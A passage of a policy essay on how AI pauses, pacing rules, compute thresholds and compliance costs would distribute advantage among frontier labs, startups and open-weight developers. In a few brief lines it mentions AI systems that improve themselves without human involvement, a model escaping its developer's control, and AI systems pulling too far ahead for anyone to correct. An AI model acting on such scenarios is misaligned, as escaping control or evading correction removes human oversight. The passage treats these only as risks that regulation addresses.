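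In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver.

Nobody can yet enforce a rule that every developer slow to half speed. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where it is answering questions about recipes. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have asked the government to support work on the technical tools that deliberate pacing would need.

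In November Amodei proposed a waiting period, which would be easier to check. His aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The other principles in his outline for legislation are risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and a rule that ties progress to safeguards. Infocom reports that under this last rule, the authorities could block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

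This works like a cap that rises as safety improves. A follower below the threshold may continue, so the gap narrows, but the leader can widen it again by satisfying the authorities first. A company with good safety research therefore gains an advantage over a rival with an equally capable model and poor safeguards. Amodei would presumably consider this a merit, since it rewards the behaviour he wants.

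The waiting period is much milder than the delay in the table because the company's researchers can keep working with older models. Freedom Bunker describes 60 to 90 days as a large share of any lab's lead, which would be right if the company stopped work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with about 80 percent of the acceleration coming from the use of AI. On those figures, Anthropic without any AI help would still progress at 1.2 times its old speed, which is 40 percent slower than with AI. In the example, a leader slowed by 40 percent for 60 to 90 days would fall back by 1 to 1.5 points. With older models still available, the loss should be smaller.

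However, the wait applies again to each new frontier model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training finished in July, in August to September and in September to October. A company that produces models this quickly would always be doing its research with a model two or three months old. If the follower has to wait as well, the leader's research assistant remains four months better than the follower's, but if the law exempts the follower, it is only one or two months better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Amodei's law would cover only labs at or near the frontier, so whether the follower is exempt depends on how legislators define "near".

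Anthropic has also restrained itself. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future ones, with safety work exempt, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has paused the general release of new frontier models. It has also delayed its next main training run by six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei called "very substantial". If the delay meant six weeks without progress, the leader in the example would lose 1.7 points, about a third of its lead. In October he had written that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

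Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and that Anthropic probably did postpone something. A rival that cannot confirm a delay has little reason to delay in response. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a cap on 22 November. He wants developers to commit to not crossing common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability a model gave to the piece of text that came next, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that always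 gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum.

Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, and nobody can tell who would benefit without knowing the limit. A limit at the perplexity of OpenAI's best unreleased model would let every rival catch up with OpenAI, while a limit at a much lower perplexity would not affect OpenAI until its models came close to it. Companies whose models have the same perplexity could still have products with different abilities, since later training and software tools add abilities that perplexity does not measure. This may be why Pachocki allows for "other measurements".

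The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would pause advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive regulation, and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect, Common Dreams (2026) reports. The pause would preserve the leaders' advantage at first, but if the regulations then let development resume below the banned level, everyone could eventually reach the same limit.

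### The lock-in objection

Smaller developers say that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage even after the slowdown ended. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share" (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*).

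Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Toronto start-up Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution, and make it harder for researchers and start-ups to compete. Perplexity, a San Francisco company, recommended scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, expected that a freeze would leave smaller firms to either sell to an incumbent or close down.

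Bellamy was criticising a freeze, while Amodei proposes pacing. Bellamy would have reason to object to pacing too, because at half speed his six-month gap becomes a twelve-month gap. But he might benefit if a law slowed only the companies at the frontier and did not count his institute among them. In the example, the six-month gap is worth 7.5 points, so if the leader went at half speed and the institute at full speed, the institute would catch up in a year.

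His claim about market share is doubtful. American companies now rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can cost as little as one-thirtieth as much to run, according to Freedom Bunker. Many buyers evidently don't need the strongest model. Followers could still compete on price and service during a freeze, unless it also barred them from making their existing models cheaper to run, which would remove their strongest competitive advantage.

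More basically, a freeze preserves a gap that already exists. The follower in the example is 5 points behind both before and after the freeze. The leader's advantage becomes harder to overcome only if something else happens in the meantime.

### How a temporary lead could become a lasting one

Money is the most obvious reason a pause could favour the leader. In the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a sceptic finds it "pretty convenient" for a company to have its competitors pause while its own billions keep coming in. The leader keeps selling its model and saves the cost of training the next one. The follower sells less and depends on investors who were funding it to catch up, and they have little reason to continue if the law forbids that. Bedoya's prediction follows quite directly from this, at least for a long freeze, but not for a cap, where investors can still expect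 the follower to catch up.

A freeze could also hurt a leader's finances if its investors have paid for growth. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning it announced the six-week delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Tech Trenches concludes that, at most, it shows investors did not see the delay as a cost.

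Computing power could matter more than cash. If a freeze applies only to models, companies can keep buying chips, and the leader, which can afford the most, can train the largest model when the freeze ends. According to Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would instead stop data centre construction. That would prevent stockpiling within the United States, but existing data centres would stay with their present owners, and newcomers could not build any. Leicht, who opposes pauses, expects a moratorium in one country to drive computing power, capital and talent abroad, where the race would start again. The American leader might then lose its advantage to a company that hardly exists today.

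A large company can keep its staff more easily than a start-up during a pause. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from improving models to alignment and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and says that they and their colleagues found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. These employees could return to their old work later. A start-up whose only project is to catch up has no other work to give its staff, and if it lets them go, the leading company may well hire them.

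During a pause, customers may stay with the leading company out of habit, or because they have built their own software around its models. Anthropic continued to release products during its months of restraint, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two further models on 9 November, so its customers had no particular reason to switch. The programmer who writes Tech Trenches complains that Claude Opus 4.6 stopped following instructions within weeks of its release, but he then went back to version 4.5, another Anthropic model. This is only one customer's experience, but such loyalty would help a leader through a pause.

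The last possibility, unpublished progress, is the hardest to check. Suppose a rule stops companies from releasing models but not from training them. Outsiders see no new products from the leader and may conclude that the gap is closing. But the leader continues to improve by 1.25 points a month, and after six months it can release a model 7.5 points better than its last, while rivals have had nothing new to study. METR's data suggest that this worry is more than theoretical, because the acceleration at Anthropic appears in models that the company had not released. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a company document for the small model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate rose to 1.9 times once it included the newer internal models.

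Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may be sincere, but either way competitors don't learn how Anthropic is speeding up.

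These effects all take time, and six weeks is too short for a start-up to lose its investors or for a leader to build many data centres. But some people want a far longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If safety does take that long, the lock-in objection to a freeze becomes serious, and the choice between a freeze and a cap may determine which companies survive.

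### What happens when a pause ends

In the 2023 debate, one opponent of a pause made an older argument, that a pause concentrates power after it ends. Proposals at the time typically restricted training models but not developing chips. The price-performance of graphics processors, the chips used for AI, had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a given budget would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the accumulated hardware immediately, and capabilities would jump. One or a few AI systems might pull so far ahead that nobody could correct their mistakes.

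The concern there was mainly about AI systems holding power, but a jump of this kind would also favour whichever companies owned the most chips when it happened. The same opponent foresaw fierce disputes among the pausing countries about when to lift the restrictions. Such disputes seem likely, and the design of the restrictions would determine who took which side. Under a cap, a leader would want the limit raised before its rivals caught up, while they would want to wait until they had.

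The numbers are much less alarming for a short pause. Over six months, hardware that doubles in price-performance every two and a half years improves by about 15 percent. Governments could also raise the permitted amount of computation step by step. The 2023 argument already addressed this option, however, and held that politicians probably would not manage such a careful exit. It also held that a pause with a firm limit on chips was not realistic.

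In a newer version of the argument, Leicht says it is fortunate that companies are already straining the limits of their chips, because this leaves little unused hardware for a new method to exploit. He thinks each jump in ability therefore has to wait for more chips, which leaves some time to deal with its risks, and that a pause could remove this delay.

Based on evidence from 2026, METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. If better methods matter more than additional chips, ideas that build up during a pause could produce a jump in capabilities when it ends, even if no hardware has built up. A pause that stopped large training runs but not research would be most likely to cause this. Amodei's waiting period partly avoids the problem because it slows the use of AI in research and lets training continue.

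### The comparison with an unrestrained race

The comparisons so far have been with companies' current positions. The objection that a pause would lock in the leader's advantage looks weaker when the alternative is an unrestrained race, because the company with the best models may also have the fastest research, so its lead could grow without a pause.

The gap in points grows as speed rises, even if the follower stays the same amount of time behind. Suppose the follower repeats everything the leader does exactly four months later. Once both companies have reached a new speed, the gap equals that speed multiplied by four months.

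| Speed of both companies | Gap in points with a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 5 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 6.5 |
| 2 times as fast | 10 |
| 3 times as fast | 15 |
| 10 times as fast | 50 |

If the race would have doubled the speed of progress, a freeze at 5 points keeps the follower's gap from growing to 10. In that case, the freeze would protect the followers compared with letting the race continue, although Bellamy expects it to protect the leaders.

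The rows for 1.3, 2 and 3 times correspond to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up, and the range around that estimate, relative to its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result surprised specialists, including some at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who makes such forecasts, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

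The index may overstate the improvement in ordinary work because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

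The last row is a guess about the future. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* estimates that software progress might become about ten times as fast once AI can fully automate AI research. It also estimates that software accounted for roughly half of recent progress, so total progress would speed up less than tenfold unless computing power also grew faster. Good ideas may become harder to find, each new model has to be trained from scratch, and experiments use a lot of computation, but the presentation treats none of these obstacles as decisive. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident.

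METR's study covered only one company, so it doesn't show how fast rivals are advancing or how quickly they can copy the leader, which matters most for the distribution of advantage. If rivals have accelerated just as much and are no further behind in time, the gap grows as in the table. If they can copy the leader more quickly than before, it may not grow at all. The public evidence does not show a leader pulling further ahead. In November, after a year in which Anthropic's progress had apparently doubled, Amodei still described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Google says that its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Unreleased models might rank differently, but outsiders can't see them.

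Release policy affects how much the leader gains from this feedback. Once a company sells a model, researchers at other companies can use it to write code and analyse experiments, subject to the seller's conditions. If the company keeps the model for its own staff, only its own research speeds up. Anthropic's present restraint comes close to the second case, because it has paused general releases of frontier models but stops its own researchers from using a new one for only 14 days. A 90-day wait would limit the leader's advantage more if it applied to the leader's own research. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even that is too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. If he is right, most of the widening in the table could happen even with the law in force.

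A follower that expects progress to double should prefer a cap, which removes the gap, and failing that a freeze, which holds the gap at 5 points, over a race that ends with it at 10. None of the smaller developers NPR quoted asked for a cap. They may doubt that the feedback is so strong, or they may value the chance of a lucky discovery that puts them in front, which these averages leave out and a freeze would take away. For a company six months behind with investors to satisfy, a small chance of winning may be worth more than the certainty of staying a close second.

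## Licences, compute thresholds and the cost of compliance

Licences and safety rules let every developer keep working, but complying with them costs money. A company has to write a safety framework, test its models, pay an outside evaluator and report incidents to the authorities. Much of this costs about the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income.

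### The fixed-cost mechanism

Suppose the rules cost each developer $10 million a year. The table gives that cost as a fraction of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Everyone pays | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

If each company normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the smallest would lose all of its profit and the largest would lose 0.2% of its profit.

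With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the largest. The middle company is now worst off, because its compliance cost relative to revenue is 100 times that of the largest company and it also competes with exempt start-ups. At a 10 percent profit margin, a company that grows past the exemption threshold needs another $100 million of revenue to earn back the $10 million compliance cost.

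If compliance has a fixed cost F and firms with revenue below T are exempt, no firm pays more than F/T of its revenue. With a fixed cost of $10 million, raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million cuts that maximum from 10 percent to 2 percent.

The leading companies may already be spending the $10 million that the example treats as a cost of the law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Such a law adds little to the leaders' costs, but a newcomer that crosses the threshold has to build a whole compliance programme.

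Other costs grow with a company's size, since a company with six frontier models has more to test than a company with one. Penalties can fall harder on small companies or grow with size, depending on how they are set. A fine of $1 million a day, the maximum in a federal draft of June 2026, would after 30 days come to 6 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, and 0.06 percent for one earning $50 billion. Fines that scale with revenue, which Anthropic has proposed, would take the same share from both.

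### Delay, legal uncertainty and discretion

A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has $30 million in the bank uses up half its money during a three-month wait for approval. The wait costs it more than the $10 million cost of compliance. A large company also loses sales of the new model, but it can keep selling the old one.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, expects the federal testing that Amodei supports to cause long waits. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and noted that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. He would be right about a regulator that had to approve every model in turn. Anthropic (2026) proposed a milder system in its Advanced AI Framework. Developers in good standing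 would undergo regular outside evaluation but would not need to queue for approval, and an agency would step in after specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Companies may also be unsure what the law requires of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for leaving the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors largely to be worked out later, even though it spelled out how federal law would override state law. Even a threshold that looks exact can be unclear. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether training computation should include failed runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a successful run and another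 3 × 10²⁵ on failures and artificial data is below a threshold of 10²⁶ if only the successful run counts, but above it if everything does. Unlike a large company with lawyers to argue the point, a small one may just train a smaller model.

The problem grows if each state counts differently. Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office soon after writing the paper, has also drafted a federal statute. He claims in the draft that a patchwork of state rules impedes competition, especially for start-ups and open-source communities. He doesn't measure this effect, but it follows from the fixed costs of compliance if each state's rules need separate work.

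The last barrier is the discretion of officials. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone from both models after what it described as about 90 minutes' warning. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restriction on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. The department used its export powers, but an AI licensing body could do the same. Anthropic had other models to sell during those weeks, whereas a start-up with only one model would have had no product.

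The episode also shows that discretion can hurt a leading company. Discretion favours companies that get on well with the officials, and these need not be the large ones. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's framework suggests holding equally capable models to the same standard, letting developers appeal quickly to a court, and making the agency sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. Appeals help small companies less, because they may run out of money before they win.

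### Who the present laws cover

The main laws use training computation to identify powerful models, and most add a test of company size.

| Law | Computation | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10²⁵ FLOP | no minimum |
| California SB 53 | above 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | above 10²⁶ | large developers, defined much as in California |

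The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may move the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

In California, a developer above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model it releases. A developer above only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect a year later, and Illinois passed its law in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the definitions in the state frontier laws as broadly similar.

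OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are almost certainly above all of these thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies building frontier systems in 2025. The European law also covers smaller companies, since it has no revenue test and its compute threshold is ten times lower. It probably covers the French start-up Mistral, whose largest models seem to have passed 10²⁵.

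California's legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' objections. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had earlier given, as examples of a threshold, revenue of about $100 million or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year.

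Congress has gone further in fitting duties to size. The June draft of a Great American AI Act would require even an ordinary "frontier developer" to reach a revenue threshold, which the state laws do not. It could also override the three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, instead has three tiers, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains:

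- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations owes transparency and incident reports.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- At $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, a developer must also retain a licensed organisation to assess it continuously. Roughly five companies qualify.

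This design places the most expensive duty on the developers best able to afford it, so it would tend to help developers behind the leaders. The lowest tier also covers a laboratory with rich investors and no sales, which would have no duties under a law based only on revenue.

### Why a fixed threshold reaches more companies

Regulators use FLOP because the count roughly tracks a model's sophistication, although the model's design and training method can change the count considerably, as Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains. The price of reaching a given count falls as chips improve. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is close to what Nvidia's H100 offered in 2025. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. The table assumes that price-performance keeps doubling every two and a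 half years.

| Threshold | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | $3.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | $35 million | $8.7 million |

These prices leave out staff, data and failed experiments, but they show how ordinary start-ups become able to afford training runs that cross a threshold meant for a few rich companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a start-up that crossed the lower threshold in five years would pay almost three times as much for compliance as for the training run.

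Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover 45 to 148. The number of companies covered should grow more slowly, because one company can train many models. If the law instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they expect it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

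The issue became a public dispute in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to test models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee a near-term disaster that would cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

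Sacks objected to the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

If the law had only a compute threshold, he would eventually be right, because the price of training is falling. But the June framework behind the bill adds a second condition. A developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the bill keeps that condition, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget stays exempt however much computation it uses.

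Sacks's warning then applies to a smaller group, companies that earn a lot from AI products and train fairly small models of their own. A seller of coding assistants with $600 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be covered by the Anthropic threshold but not by California's. The $10 million would be 1.7 percent of its revenue. If it sold the same model in Europe, it would already have to meet the EU's rules for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. "Most of Silicon Valley" looks like an exaggeration, at least while the revenue and spending tests remain in place.

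Safety advocates had the opposite objection, that the draft made dangerous models too hard to stop. On 18 October, Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to revisit the risk thresholds and the wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

An agency could update an outdated threshold, and the June framework calls for a review at least once a year. But many companies distrust a regulator with that power. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes an early reading of the FRONTIER Act that found no threat to open-source AI in the text but condemned the bill because the regulator could change the thresholds. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers such rulemaking powers very strong in the FRONTIER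 Act and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's draft. He allows that the draft's powers might be weak for a reason, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones. Under the draft, however, only Congress could update the threshold.

### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should directly identify the companies it covers instead of starting with their models. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. They point out that American law often regulates banks and insurers this way because financial products change quickly, but regulates medicines one at a time because drug development is slow.

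Training computation is a weak measure of danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such models also improve when they get more computing power while answering, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, competed with leading American models but also used relatively little training computation. The usual estimate is six times the number of active parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

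Anthropic's framework suggests eventually adding a threshold based on dangerous abilities, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering such an ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. A threshold based on annual spending does not create this incentive, since a company knows its spending without investigating its models.

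They also argue that some dangers cannot be traced to a single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to notice a disloyal employee, or run many small models together. A law that covers the company can deal with all of these without having to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

The distributive argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that a high spending threshold spares small companies and reduces the pressure towards concentration. If the threshold is $1 billion of research spending, a $10 million compliance cost adds at most 1 percent to a covered company's research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies should have to do. The rules could range from light disclosure to supervision as strict as a nuclear power plant's, and stricter rules would give exempt rivals a larger advantage.

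They raise two objections themselves. The first is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay below the line. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They worry more about the second, that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer for regulating those.

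An exemption based on spending also favours some developers over others. A laboratory that gets free chips from a government or pays lower salaries can do the same research for less, so it stays exempt longer than a rival that pays market prices. The exemption helps small companies most when they are frugal, but the safety rule would miss a very frugal company with a dangerous model.

A law can cover the right companies and still require too little of them. Ramakrishnan, quoted by Mowshowitz, called Anthropic's draft "astonishingly bad", even though Anthropic's framework includes his $1 billion figure.

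### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Economists have studied the side effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It applied to businesses of every size, unlike the AI laws.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring visits. One week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for EU users. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of each company's market share. By this measure, a 17 percent increase would shift a market split 80/20 between two suppliers to about 88/12. Suppliers belonging to Google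 and Facebook accounted for much of the increase found in the study.

The overall changes were quick and fairly large, but they lasted less than a year and had disappeared by the end of 2018. They persisted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. This is weak support for the idea that compliance costs entrench leading firms.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a more lasting loss. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, they found that about a third of the available apps left after the GDPR took effect and that the entry of new apps fell by half. They then modelled how many apps enter the market and how much people value them, and estimated that the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Nobody can tell in advance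 which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters thousands of unpromising ones also prevents a few that people would have valued highly.

A comparison over time cannot fully separate the GDPR's effects from those of other changes in the Play Store, and the estimated long-run losses depend on the model's assumptions. Still, the two studies together give good reason to think that compliance costs affect small firms.

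The disappearance of apps under regulation is a poor guide to how rules will affect the largest AI developers. Many apps cost little to make and earn almost nothing, so a small extra cost is enough to drive them out. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that frontier models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Spending $10 million on compliance adds about 3 percent to a $300 million project, which would make few companies give up. The AI laws also exempt small developers, who are the closest equivalent to the makers of those apps, or lighten their burden.

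In the Johnson study, the law left websites to choose which suppliers to drop, and this part of the study applies better to AI. A hospital or bank buying an AI model might likewise prefer a supplier with a published safety framework and an outside evaluation, even if the law exempts smaller suppliers from both. A start-up that relied on the exemption would then save $10 million but lose the customer.

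The GDPR is also a closer comparison for laws on how businesses use AI. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users, though not from small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a business could have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. A bill like that would affect far more companies than SB 53, including many with no safety staff.

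### Direct evidence on AI compliance costs

Evidence from the AI laws themselves is thin. At the end of November 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, and developers do not appear to have published what they spend on complying with it. Anthropic's remark that the law formalises existing practice suggests a small extra cost for the leading developers, but Anthropic was arguing for the bill at the time. The law's requirements are also light, because the audits were removed from the bill.

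Audits would cost more, and how much depends on who may perform them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. That would keep costs down for a mid-sized company but make the checks less useful. Licensing should improve the checks, but with few licensed evaluators, prices would rise and developers might have to wait. Anthropic's earlier framework mentions an industry-wide fund to pay evaluators. If contributions depended on revenue, the cost would no longer be a heavier burden for smaller companies.

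A dispute in Massachusetts gives some indirect evidence that compliance costs do not reliably protect large companies from competition. A proposal in the state Senate would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If such costs reliably protected large companies, all three would probably be on the same side.

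For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, compliance would have to cost $100 million a year to equal 10 percent of that budget. Nothing in SB 53 looks nearly that expensive. Continuous outside assessment and approval before every release might cost that much, mainly because of the delays.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) and cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. The same safety rule can therefore affect open and closed developers very differently.

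When the Commerce Department acted in June, Anthropic could switch off two models for everyone. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its download page but could not remove the copies on other people's computers. A regulator that cannot correct a mistake later has good reason to demand more evidence before release, so the developer of an open-weight model is likely to wait longer.

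Safeguards matter even more. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users, but anyone with a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would assess the risk that remains after a developer's active safeguards, so a closed model might pass while an identical model with open weights failed. The rule would treat open and closed models alike if they could not do serious harm even without safeguards. As models become more capable, though, it would increasingly favour companies that keep their weights private.

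Some duties cost open developers less. They don't have to protect weights from theft once they have published them, and they have no records of their users' conversations to search for incidents. They may also be exempt altogether, since a developer that gives its model away often earns too little to reach a revenue threshold. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act saw it as an attempt to kill open source. Mowshowitz describes defenders replying that the bill in practice put no restrictions on open models and expensive ones on the closed frontier laboratories. If the defenders were right, the bill would help open developers compete, but their reply did not persuade the opponents.

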